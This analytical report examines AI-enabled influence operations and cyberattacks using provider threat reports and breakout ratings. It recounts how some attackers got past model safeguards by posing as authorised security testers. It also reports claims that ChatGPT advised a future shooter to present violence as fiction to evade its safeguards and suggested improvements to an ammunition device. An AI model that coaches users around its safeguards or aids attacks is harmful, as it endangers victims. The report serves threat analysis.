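| One | The content stays on one platform and in one community. | Twitter bots repeat a message and retweet only each other. |
| Two | It appears on several platforms but stays in one community, or reaches several communities on one platform. | The Russian operation Secondary Infektion posted forged documents on more than 300 platforms and forums, where real users mostly ignored them. |
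| Three | Several communities share it on each of several platforms. | In late 2020, influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela began to pick up posts from the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage. |
| Four | Mainstream media report it uncritically. | In 2017 the Los Angeles Times embedded two tweets by Russian trolls in an article about Starbucks. |
| Five | Celebrities or politicians amplify it. | Jeremy Corbyn, then leader of the British opposition, presented leaked trade documents that Secondary Infektion had planted online. |
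| Six | It causes, or credibly threatens to cause, a policy response or action in the real world. | Pakistan's government summoned the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation known as Indian Chronicles. |

The categories don't measure audience size. A partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers stays in Category One as long as its posts reach only people who already agree with it. Nimmo ranks celebrities, including political candidates, above newspapers because a candidate can prompt coverage in many outlets at once and a pop star can reach people who don't follow the news.

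A long campaign can also move between categories, so Nimmo recommends rating it moment by moment. In November 2020 he found a Spamouflage video that only the network's own accounts had shared, which made it Category Two. Another of the network's videos reached Category Five when Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to his 1.7 million followers.

Nimmo meant investigators to use the scale to set priorities. He advises those with leads on two operations to start with the one in the higher category. It may be better to keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident who runs it, while a Category Five or Six operation probably needs immediate exposure. His advice is close to the allocation version of the proposal, with spread as the measure of size.

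The Breakout Scale measures only what Nimmo calls "potential impact". A campaign has to reach people to persuade them, but many who see its messages will ignore them. EU DisinfoLab's *Decoding disinformation impact frameworks and indicators* (2025) compares six ways of assessing disinformation and finds that the scale gives more weight to reach than to harm. Harm counts mainly at the top of the scale, as a policy response, an action or a call for violence. To find out whether a campaign changed anyone's attitudes, researchers often have to study the people who saw it, which takes much longer than counting platforms. *Measuring the Effects of Influence Operations* (Bateman, Hickok and colleagues, 2021) reviewed such studies and concluded that influence operations can measurably affect beliefs and behaviour, but that the research did not yet answer policymakers' most pressing questions.

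The scale is also a poor measure of damage to one targeted person, because a campaign against that person can succeed by silencing them even if nobody else notices it. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described a campaign that spread a false report of the death of the dissident Jie Lijian, with an obituary and photographs of a gravestone. OpenAI found that Voice of America had reported such a campaign in 2023. The same user claimed that operators had provoked another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI couldn't confirm the complaints, but X had restricted Hui's account by late November 2025.

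*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* makes a broader version of this objection, arguing that the Breakout Scale suits operations that try to go viral but not those that work by joining a community or building relationships with individuals. It quotes Anthropic, which asked for new frameworks for such operations in April 2025. Anthropic was still using the Breakout Scale in September 2026.

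### Nine operations on Claude

Anthropic described nine influence operations in its September 2026 report and rated eight of them.

| Target or subject | Who ran it | Accounts on Claude | Outlets and accounts elsewhere | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central African Republic | A Russian-speaking organiser linked to a Russian state influence network | One | A radio station, Telegram channels and local news outlets | Four |
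| Iranian and foreign audiences | People working in or for three Iranian state propaganda institutions | Three | More than 100 channels on Iranian platforms | Three |
| Rural Bangladesh | One man | 29 | Facebook, YouTube and TikTok channels, number unknown | Three |
| Muslim Brotherhood and Sudan | One person linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE) | One | About 300 social media accounts and a front organisation | Three |
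| Malaysia | A Turkish technology company | One | About 1,000 X accounts and a fake news site | Two |
| Six continents (GTG-54002) | A French advertising agency | One | About 70 fake news sites and more than 320 X accounts | Two |
| Iranians at home and abroad (MEK) | At least four staff of the movement's media | Several | The movement's television, radio and social media | Two |
| Kenya | One person | One | Fake accounts on one platform | One |
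| Moldova, Latin America, Africa and a global audience | Individuals producing content for Russian state media | Four | Sputnik, RIA Novosti and RT | None given |

The Malaysian operation looks the most impressive in its methods and scale, but Anthropic found no evidence that its material reached authentic communities. Its operators used census and electoral data to target voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies, and advertised the system as "military-grade". They ran about a thousand fake X accounts, each of which behaved normally for a while before they used it. Customers could choose how many artificial views a politician's posts received, and one asked for a million on the prime minister's account. The operators' dashboard recorded millions of views, which is a good reason to distrust view counts as a measure of reach.

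In the Central African Republic, by contrast, the operator used a single Claude account to prepare scripts and posts for Radio Lengo Songo, a station in the capital, Bangui. According to All Eyes on Wagner, the Russian mercenary group Wagner created and funded the station in 2017. The operators also got their material onto the national broadcaster by offering places on a Russian training programme for journalists in exchange for airtime, so local listeners heard it as ordinary news.

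The station had listeners before anyone there used Claude, while the Malaysian operators had to build an audience from nothing. Anthropic reports that real reach was widest where state media distributed the content. To judge which operation is likely to reach people, a provider should therefore check what outlets the operator controls before counting fake accounts.

The number of operators is no better a guide to how much a campaign achieves. The Kenyan user reached only Category One. According to Anthropic, the Bangladeshi man and the operator linked to the UAE each reached Category Three, as did the people working for three Iranian institutions. But a single operator may have powerful backers. The UAE-linked operator's instructions named senior officials as the intended recipients of the work.

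Some of these ratings are hard to reconcile with Nimmo's definitions. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, but it found no evidence that they reached anyone beyond the channels that posted them. By Nimmo's criteria that is Category Two, where Anthropic put the Malaysian operation on much the same evidence. The MEK network's rating is also puzzling next to that of the Russian operation in Central Africa. Anthropic gave the MEK network a Two because it distributed its material through the movement's own media, although these include television and shortwave radio. The Russian operation also used a station that its own side had founded, but it got a Four. Pickup by other local outlets may explain the difference, but Anthropic doesn't say so. A gap of one category between two of Anthropic's cases is therefore weak evidence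 that one spread further than the other.

Even an accurate rating would leave out much of what the MEK operators did. They had Claude read about 8,400 of the activist's posts so they could impersonate him on Telegram, and they analysed nearly 52,000 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. They also sorted people by city, occupation and arrest history. Files like these could endanger the people in them if the Iranian authorities obtained them, however few people saw the group's propaganda.

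The UAE-linked operator wanted to reach only a small audience. The operator wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the United Nations Human Rights Council and made sure that neither speech mentioned the UAE. Anthropic couldn't confirm whether the testimony reached its intended audience. If it did, reaching a few dozen diplomats might have mattered more than getting a million views on X.

### OpenAI's ratings

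OpenAI's cases follow the same pattern. The Chinese "cyber special operations", as the user called them, had at least hundreds of staff, but the posts against Sanae Takaichi that OpenAI found had almost no audience. By 28 November 2025, no version of the campaign's YouTube video had more than four views, and its most popular meme on Pixiv, a Japanese art site, had 108 views. OpenAI probably didn't find everything. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days.

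One account, probably in Russia, did better by Nimmo's measure, and OpenAI rated its operation at the low end of Category Four. OpenAI named the operation "No Bell" because the user had written an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize to annoy Donald Trump's team. The user posted on Facebook Pages that posed as African news outlets, the largest of which had about 3,000 followers. But several African news websites published articles under the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a researcher with a Norwegian doctorate. OpenAI found 53 articles under his name but no credible evidence that he exists.

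OpenAI gave the same rating to "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending Konstantin Rudnev, a Russian under arrest in Argentina as the alleged leader of a cult. Its operators, working from several countries, filled the comments under Rolling Stone Argentina's music posts with complaints about the magazine's coverage of Rudnev. Their own Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but a few regional news sites carried their articles.

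The Russian network Rybar has a far larger audience, with about 1.4 million subscribers to its main Telegram channel. A tweet that one of its associates generated with ChatGPT had over 150,000 views. OpenAI put this operation only at the top of Category Three because it saw no mainstream outlet repeating the material. Nimmo's ordering makes sense if people trust a newspaper more than an anonymous account, but a Category Four operation has not necessarily reached more people than a Category Three one.

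That tweet was part of a batch that varied in reach, which OpenAI attributed mostly to the popularity of the accounts. It came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least successful tweet, with 57 views, came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI found only six tweets from the batch, so it couldn't rule out that one was simply better written.

In August 2026 OpenAI put the International Burke Institute campaign at the lower end of Category Three. Its operators had built an elaborate front that included a "sovereignty index" rating Russia favourably and a list of experts that named Noam Chomsky. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from other people's work. Most of the campaign's social media posts drew few views, though its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI considered the infrastructure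 more significant than the audience, because the operators could have expanded it later.

### The report on data centres

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two campaigns that reached almost nobody, each using a group of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans on X and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often linking to genuine news stories. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" posted cartoons and comments against American trade and technology policy.

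OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One. Its report gives no rating for the data centre campaign, but CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, a news article about it, lists the two campaigns' ratings as 1 and 2, which would put the data centre campaign in Category Two.

Part of the report covers attacks on OpenAI's reputation on another company's platform, rather than misuse of ChatGPT. OpenAI found X accounts whose owners falsely claimed that a leak of their ChatGPT data had harmed them. None of these accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The company linked them to "Tech and Tariffs" because they reposted its material, and because accounts from both groups quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. This is reasonable evidence of a connection.

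OpenAI has an interest in the subject because it needs data centres, which many Americans don't want nearby. In August its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that "people hate data centers" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Clearly, people hate data centers*). CyberScoop noted that the company "is not a neutral party". The Next Web's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to fuel opposition* (2026) called the timing convenient, because the company can more easily promote data centres as a way to compete with China if some of the opposition is foreign.

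The timing also mattered politically because Republican members of Congress had just asked for an inquiry into foreign influence on the data centre debate, and some investors were claiming that China paid local protesters. NPR's *The theory taking the rich by storm* reported that the investors had no direct evidence and cited a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their own communities. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, had looked for a coordinated Chinese effort and told NPR, "We haven't found much." Graphika, which had followed the debate across several platforms for a year, said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that Americans were leading it.

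A politician could easily cite the report for a theory it doesn't support. Within days, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, used it in a policy brief, *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026), to argue that some nations will use deception to stop their rivals from building AI.

OpenAI did not exaggerate the campaign's effect. It wrote that it had found no evidence of meaningful breakout, and Nimmo told reporters that the debate had existed before the operators joined it. The critics mostly questioned OpenAI's motives, not its evidence about the accounts. In 2022, fake accounts from the Spamouflage network attacked an Australian company that planned to process rare earths in Texas, according to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute and the security company Mandiant. That precedent makes a Chinese campaign against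 a competing American industry quite believable.

But measured by reach, this was one of the least important operations that either company has published. Nimmo's guidance suggests watching such operations for longer before exposing them, though OpenAI had already banned the accounts and had less to gain by waiting. OpenAI's stated reason for publishing was that Chinese operators were testing their messages against "a foundation of US technological leadership". A provider that judges importance in this way will tend to notice attacks on its own industry. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have written a similar report about fifty fake accounts that praised data centres.

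The report probably made far more people aware of the campaign than had ever seen its posts. The news coverage was critical, so it wouldn't count as a breakout to Category Four. But some readers may now suspect that a neighbour who complains about electricity prices is repeating Chinese propaganda.

### Weak campaigns or early detection?

The low ratings might mean that most influence operations are weak, or that providers catch them before they grow. Anthropic favours the second explanation in several cases, saying it disrupted the operations before they could build an audience. This is plausible in the Malaysian case. The operators registered their fake news site's domain on 10 May 2026, and Anthropic's report covers disruptions up to August, so the site had a few months at most.

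Early disruption is a less convincing explanation for the small audience of the French agency's network. Anthropic says it disrupted this operation early, but the network seems to have run for several months, because the agency registered its domains in mid-2025 and the report covers only disruptions from December onwards. The people behind the Burke Institute registered its website in February 2025, about eighteen months before OpenAI exposed them. In 2020, Spamouflage was already posting videos that hardly anyone watched. These operators had plenty of time but reached few people.

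Some campaigns may look feeble partly because social media companies limited them. The companies removed the accounts attacking Takaichi within days, and Meta banned the "No Bell" Pages. If social networks already prevent most of the harm, an extra investigator at an AI company will prevent less harm than the size of the campaign suggests.

There is still a good argument for watching weak campaigns, because they occasionally succeed. Secondary Infektion failed with almost everything it posted, then reached a candidate for prime minister weeks before a British election. Researchers could identify its role because they had studied its habits while it was obscure.

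AI makes it easier to keep trying. If, for illustration, each fake article had a one in 5,000 chance of catching a politician's or newspaper's attention, an operator who published 300 would have about a 6% chance of at least one success. One who published 8,913, the French network's known total, would have about an 83% chance. The real odds are unknown and depend on who posts the articles. If the accounts have no followers, the chance could be close to zero however many articles they publish. Anthropic found no such success for the French network.

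We can't tell from the published cases which explanation is right, because selection biases them in both directions. Anthropic chose its most notable cases, which may have reached more people than the average operation. But operators careful enough to escape notice may also be better at reaching people, and their campaigns would not appear in any takedown report.

AI companies also see only some of these campaigns. The Chinese user described operations that relied on models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, running on the operators' own computers. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks of all kinds between February 2024 and October 2025, but that figure includes only published cases. An outsider would need to know how many operations the company found but didn't report, and how far those had spread, to judge how selective the reports are.

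Providers could make the ratings more useful with little extra work by publishing one for every influence operation they ban, including unremarkable ones, and asking an outside researcher to check a sample. They could also rate each campaign again six months after the ban. If most of the banned campaigns were still running and still had no audience, that would suggest they were already weak before the ban.

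## Does a large cyber campaign still need a large group?

Hacking is easier to measure than propaganda because investigators can often establish which organisations an attacker got into. That makes it a good test of whether one person can now do as much as a group. Cases published since August 2025 suggest that a single hacker can reach as many victims as a team by handing most of the work to AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They give less support to the stronger claim that an attacker's resources no longer show how dangerous the attacker is.

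### 832 banned accounts

Most of the statistics come from Anthropic. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic banned more hackers than this in that year, and the researchers picked the accounts with enough detail to show which techniques the user had tried, so the sample isn't random. Someone who was banned the same day they asked for a single piece of malware would probably not have been included.

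The researchers summarised what each user did and matched it to ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. ATT&CK sorts techniques under 14 tactics, the aims of an attack's different stages, such as getting in, hiding and copying data out. They recorded 13,873 observations covering all 14 tactics and 482 techniques, and the median account used 16 techniques.

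Most users wanted help with preparation. Two thirds of them (560) used Claude to write malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement, which means moving from one hacked machine to others on the same network.

The study treats each account as one actor, although Anthropic has elsewhere found one man using 29 accounts and more than a dozen customers using a single account. It doesn't report how many people used each account or how much money they had, so it can't directly compare groups with individuals.

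### Why the risk score adds

Guru and her co-authors scored each account's risk from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points are for threat, which covers how clearly the user means harm, how skilled they are, what investigators know about them from other sources, and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 are for what the researchers call vulnerability, meaning how much the model could help with the requested harm and how far the user's interface allows automation. The remaining 30 are for actual or potential impact. Group size is not scored separately.

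Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply such factors, so the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. This makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack that lacks an essential ingredient will fail. Guru and colleagues wanted to know which users deserve attention, and they give two examples that multiplication would miss. One is a beginner who, while experimenting, accidentally produces a program that could spread from computer to computer. The other is a criminal who has built working malware but has no known victim yet. The next table adds invented scores for both, and for a user who is middling on every part. The last column is the product of the three parts, each divided by its maximum, rescaled to 100.

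| Invented user | Threat (of 35) | Vulnerability (of 35) | Impact (of 30) | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner with an accidental weapon | 0 | 35 | 24 | 59 | 0 |
| Criminal with no known victim | 28 | 28 | 0 | 56 | 0 |
| Middling user | 14 | 14 | 12 | 40 | 6 |

A provider that multiplied the points would investigate the middling user and ignore the other two. Adding them has the disadvantage that the total doesn't predict success, so an account with 60 points isn't necessarily twice as likely to do damage as one with 30.

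*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* has a different purpose, which is to estimate the harm that hackers will do in a year. It multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each one makes, the chance of success, and the harm per success. Suppose 100 hackers each make ten attempts, one in twenty attempts succeeds, and each success costs the victim $20,000. The yearly harm is then $1 million. If AI lets each hacker make ten times as many attempts, or brings in ten times as many hackers, the harm rises to $10 million. But a provider would have 100 people to find in the first case and 1,000 in the second. Anthropic's score can't separate these effects because it rates one account at a time.

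### What went with a high score

Security teams have traditionally judged attackers partly by their skill and by the range of techniques they use. In this sample, neither correlated strongly with the rest of the score. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and tools. The correlation between that grade and the rest of the score was only r = 0.28, which means skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. The number of techniques had a similarly weak correlation, at r = 0.27. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users tried about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

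Using Claude for lateral movement was the clearest sign of a risky account. The 54 accounts that did so had a mean score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. These users wanted help inside a victim's network, where attackers have to react to what they find. Part of the gap probably comes from how the score is built, since someone who has already broken in is likely to get more points for impact. More than nine in ten accounts never used Claude this way, so looking for lateral movement alone would miss most offenders.

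The weak correlation with skill may partly result from how accounts got into the sample. If investigators notice accounts because the user is either very skilled or doing obvious damage, unskilled users who do no damage will rarely appear, and many of those who do appear will be skilled or damaging but not both. Skill and danger could therefore be more strongly correlated among all hackers than among these 832. Grading skill from prompts also introduces errors, since an expert who gives brief orders may look like a beginner.

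Skill is also different from resources, since a well-funded agency can employ mediocre hackers. The study shows that skill and breadth are poor predictors of an account's other risks, but it doesn't test money or staff as predictors.

### Did hackers become more dangerous?

The share of accounts scoring medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Almost all of this rise was probably from low to medium. Anthropic gave eleven months of the data to the American telecoms company Verizon for its annual study of data breaches. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, reports that fewer than 1% of the 793 accounts in that version were rated high or critical.

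Users' requests changed less. Attempts to list the user accounts inside a victim's systems became 8.9% more common, and automated copying of stolen data 6.2% more common. Building attack tools became 12% less common, and phishing 8.6% less common. The median number of techniques stayed at 16.

Guru and her co-authors acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. In the first half, the sample had about one account at medium risk or above for every two at low risk. In the second half, it had about 1.3 for every one at low risk. If better detection explained the whole rise and the mix of hackers hadn't changed, Anthropic's chance of catching and documenting a riskier account would have had to grow by a factor of about two and a half relative to its chance for a low-risk one.

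That is a large change, but Anthropic was improving this kind of detection at the time. After an extortion case it published in August 2025, it began building a classifier for similar activity. After detecting an espionage campaign that September, it improved its other classifiers for hacking. Both changes came around the middle of the study period. The classifiers also contribute to the impact score, so changing them could have altered an account's score even if the user's behaviour stayed the same.

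Some of the increase is probably real, since outsiders also found more hackers using agents in 2026, but the published figures don't show how much. Anthropic could find out by randomly sampling all the accounts it banned for hacking in each half, including those with little detail, and scoring them with the same classifiers.

### One operator, many victims

The extortion case shows what one person could already do in the summer of 2025. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's tool for writing and running programs, against at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude helped to get into the networks, sorted the stolen files and studied the victims' finances to work out how much to demand. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000. Anthropic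 doesn't say whether anyone paid. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) found that 69% of ransomware victims didn't pay, and that the median payment was $139,875, which is within the range this criminal demanded.

The lone hacktivist in Anthropic's September 2026 report, a French speaker it calls GTG-50029, tracked 42 targets connected with European politics, including parties, media outlets and think tanks. The hacker got into at least 14 of them and took about 140,000 records, which included people's political opinions, from a campaign-management platform. They also built a search engine that combined stolen data with tens of millions of records from older leaks, and published it so that anyone could search by name for people affiliated with a particular political movement. Anthropic says one person created the entire search platform.

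Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, which Anthropic identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group and called "well-resourced, professionally coordinated". The group attacked about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. GTG-1002 is the only actor for which Guru and her co-authors report the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones.

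GTG-1002 differed in how it combined the techniques. Its operators built a system in which Claude Code ran other programs, read the results and chose the next step, while people approved the important decisions. Most of those programs were standard security tools that anyone can download. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked on a break-in for one to four hours, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing it. At that ratio, one person could supervise more than twenty such tasks at once, so a campaign like this no longer needs a large group.

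The ratio is probably optimistic. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as login details that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. That was in 2025, with older models than those now on sale.

Some cases fall between a group and an individual. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates had their own tools and ways of working, but Anthropic concluded from their methods and aims that they belonged to the same operation. One searched 1.8 million phone apps for passwords and keys that developers had left inside. Another collected login tokens from more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A provider that saw only one of these accounts would see what looked like a lone criminal, and would have to investigate to find any connection to a group.

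Another group, GTG-10007, included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. Its members targeted about 50 organisations, and one of their automated workflows found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in one month. Finding such flaws used to take specialists, so this is better evidence that AI has given small teams new abilities than the victim counts are. However, the flaws came from the group's own testing, and Anthropic says its members worked hands-on only against victims in China.

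### Reports from outside Anthropic

Anthropic chose which of these cases to publish, and a lone hacker with many victims makes a more striking case than one with none. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (2026) repeats the company's conclusion but adds no new cases. Amazon and Reuters each describe a hacker whom someone outside Anthropic discovered, so their accounts are better checks.

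Amazon Web Services' *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal, or a very small group, who broke into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. The attacker looked for internet-reachable devices with weak passwords, and used AI models from at least two companies to write tools and plan each step. Amazon thought the amount of custom software would normally suggest a well-funded development team.

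Amazon also said the attacker had low to medium skill and couldn't fix an attack that failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan. They largely failed at anything beyond the simplest automated methods, and moved on when a victim had good defences. In this case AI made the attacker much more productive but did not make them highly skilled.

By October 2026, agents could do more of the adapting themselves. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker observed by Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge. The hacker gave the agents fewer than 100 Chinese characters of instructions on tactics. In about three weeks, the agents tried more than 1,200 websites and broke into over 100, including sites belonging to the tractor maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. At one large company, they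 found no weakness in the main application, so they searched for related systems and spent hours breaking in through one.

Fagerland estimated the cost at about $5,000, or $50 for each successful break-in. A typical success took around 23 hours, so the successes alone add up to some 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work for one person. That excludes the roughly 1,100 attempts that hadn't succeeded.

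Reuters couldn't determine how much data the hacker took. Deere said it had no indication that anyone had accessed sensitive information, and another victim, SharkNinja, said the site held only product support information. A hundred break-ins of this kind may do less harm than one data theft from a hospital.

Other reports suggest the same. *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies* (Kashif, 2026) covers an amateur who took a similar approach, and the Reuters story mentions two investigations by the Israeli company Gambit Security. In one, Russian-speaking extortionists broke into seven organisations with the help of a commercial coding tool. In the other, AI agents helped break into 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit card records.

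Both Amazon and Fagerland found their hackers because the hackers left files or tools exposed on the internet. This evidence therefore also overrepresents careless hackers, who are probably more often amateurs than spies. The reports show that small actors can run large campaigns, but not what share of large campaigns they run.

Verizon's figures on attackers' use of AI come from accounts that Anthropic banned, so they are not another independent check. Verizon itself compared the techniques with known malware. The median technique already appeared in 55 known examples of malware, and fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Munera quotes Verizon's conclusion that the main effect of AI is "currently operational", meaning that it automates and speeds up familiar methods. This conclusion fits the Amazon case well and the students in Hunan less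 well, though Verizon's data on AI use end in February 2026.

### What resources still tell a provider

The next table compares the main cases. The victim counts aren't strictly comparable, since an "entry" may be a firewall, a website or a whole company.

| Case | People behind it | Targets | Entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, espionage | A state-sponsored group, size unknown | About 30 | A handful |
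| GTG-20006, espionage | Apparently several operators | More than 20 organisations | Email taken from at least eight |
| GTG-10007, Hunan | Several, including two students | About 50 | At least two companies |
| Extortion, 2025 | One | Unknown | At least 17 |
| GTG-50029, hacktivism | One | 42 | At least 14 |
| Firewalls (AWS) | One, or a very small group | Unknown | More than 600 devices |
| Websites (Claims Journal) | One | More than 1,200 | More than 100 |

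In this small and selected set, the number of victims falls as the number of people rises. One reason is that criminals can take whichever victims are easiest, while spies want particular ones. The website hacker succeeded about one time in twelve, which is enough if any online shop will do. A spy who needs a certain ministry's email can't make up for failing there by breaking in somewhere else.

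GTG-20006, whose activity Anthropic says is consistent with public reporting on the Russian group Midnight Blizzard, shows this kind of persistence. When security software recognised the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until it was no longer detected. The operators took over hotels' Wi-Fi suppliers to reach guests with links to Ukraine, and spent several days working out how a stolen drone vision system functioned. GTG-1002 apparently passed its access to other teams for continued use once it had the intelligence it wanted. An organisation can sustain this work for years, and it has people who know what to do with a stolen design. None of the lone hackers in these reports did anything comparable, although the hacktivist did tamper with a victim's backups, probably to get back in after a clean-up.

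Persistence also takes less human effort now, because an agent doesn't get bored. The agents in the Reuters story worked for hours on a problem that would probably have made Amazon's attacker give up in February. If that continues, a group's main advantage will be knowing whom to attack and what the stolen material is worth.

Anthropic's claim that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation is about inferring the attacker from the attack. Suppose that ten state agencies and two criminals were once able to run a large campaign, and that each was equally likely to try. An investigator who found such a campaign could be 83% sure that a state was responsible. If the number of capable criminals rises to forty, the figure falls to 20%. The agencies are still as dangerous, and a provider that learns that an account belongs to one of them still has good reason to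 investigate it quickly. But the provider can no longer assume that an account without an agency behind it is harmless.

Anthropic argues that the main difference between state and criminal hackers is now intent, but users can lie about their intent. GTG-1002's operators told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences. The 2025 extortionist also claimed to be an authorised tester. Genuine testers make many of the same requests, and Anthropic now handles some of the riskier ones through a programme for verified users.

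The company is also changing its detectors to look for how users link the stages of an attack, because Guru and her co-authors expect it to become common for hackers to ask for help inside a victim's network. This evidence doesn't require finding a second person or account. The hacktivist had no accomplices for a provider to find, and used stolen keys, so the campaign's requests were mixed with those of the paying customers who owned the keys.

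## What harm do individuals acting alone do with AI?

If cases were ranked by number of victims, a lone hacker with a hundred victims would still rank high. Other individuals would rank low despite doing serious harm. In Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, a teenager acting alone killed eight people eight months after OpenAI closed the teenager's ChatGPT account. AI-generated sexual images of real women come from a great many people acting separately, each of whom may make only a few.

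### A closed account

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar. She had described scenes of gun violence over several days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. About a dozen employees debated what to do. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported that some took the messages as a sign of real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities. The leaders decided against it, and OpenAI closed the account.

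Van Rootselaar opened a second account and went on using ChatGPT. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it did not detect her. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to the Canadian government that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the shooter's name became public.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, by then 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant, injured about two dozen other people and killed herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national police force, after the attack.

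People still dispute who made the decision in June 2025. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes complaints that accuse OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, of overruling investigators who had judged the threat credible. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of that team was involved. He said the investigators report to him and public relations played no part. No court has tested either account.

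By both accounts, OpenAI's systems picked out one user who had no accomplices or audience, and staff spent time on her case. Work on propaganda networks therefore did not stop the company from noticing an individual at Tumbler Ridge. A provider that acted only against organised users would have done worse, because it would have had no reason to close her account. OpenAI's enforcement failed later, when the company decided not to call the police and when its ban did not keep her out.

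ChatGPT's own contribution is less clear. Mother Jones, an American magazine, reported in autumn 2026 that the chatbot had advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional, and that it had suggested improvements to an ammunition device she had 3D-printed. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) summarises both claims, at least one of which relied on unnamed sources. If they are accurate, the case involves uplift, meaning how much more someone can do with AI than without it, and better refusals might have helped. If they aren't, OpenAI's main involvement was seeing warning signs, and the important question is whom it should have told.

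### Target, means and timing

O'Leary wrote that reviewers in June 2025 "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met OpenAI's threshold for a referral. The Standard quotes the company's wording as a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others". A detailed plan with no date would meet the "or" version but not the "and" version, which OpenAI's later statements use.

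The letter implies that reviewers had looked for the target, weapon and timing of a planned attack. A user who named a school, a rifle in a relative's cupboard and next Friday would supply all three. Another user who spent a week describing shootings at a school that might be real or invented may be just as dangerous, but would supply none of them clearly.

A test like this helps different reviewers reach the same decision, and it separates people with plans from the much larger number who write thrillers or vent their anger. But it measures how much the user has told the chatbot, so someone who keeps the date to herself, or asks for everything as fiction, will not meet it however serious she is.

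OpenAI has since loosened the criteria. Reviewers who see a risk of imminent violence may now refer a user even if the user hasn't discussed the target, means or timing, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that under these rules the company would have referred the account it banned in June 2025.

OpenAI's April 2026 statement of practice has the same flexibility but makes a firmer commitment than before. In an earlier post, OpenAI wrote that reviewers "can" report someone who poses an imminent threat to others, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*. In the April statement, it wrote "we notify law enforcement".

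Both versions of the rules require the danger to be imminent. Van Rootselaar attacked eight months after OpenAI closed her account, which is hardly imminent in the ordinary sense. If the new rules would have covered her, OpenAI must now be interpreting "imminent" loosely and deciding mostly by whether the danger is credible. The company hasn't published the criteria its reviewers use, so outsiders can't check this.

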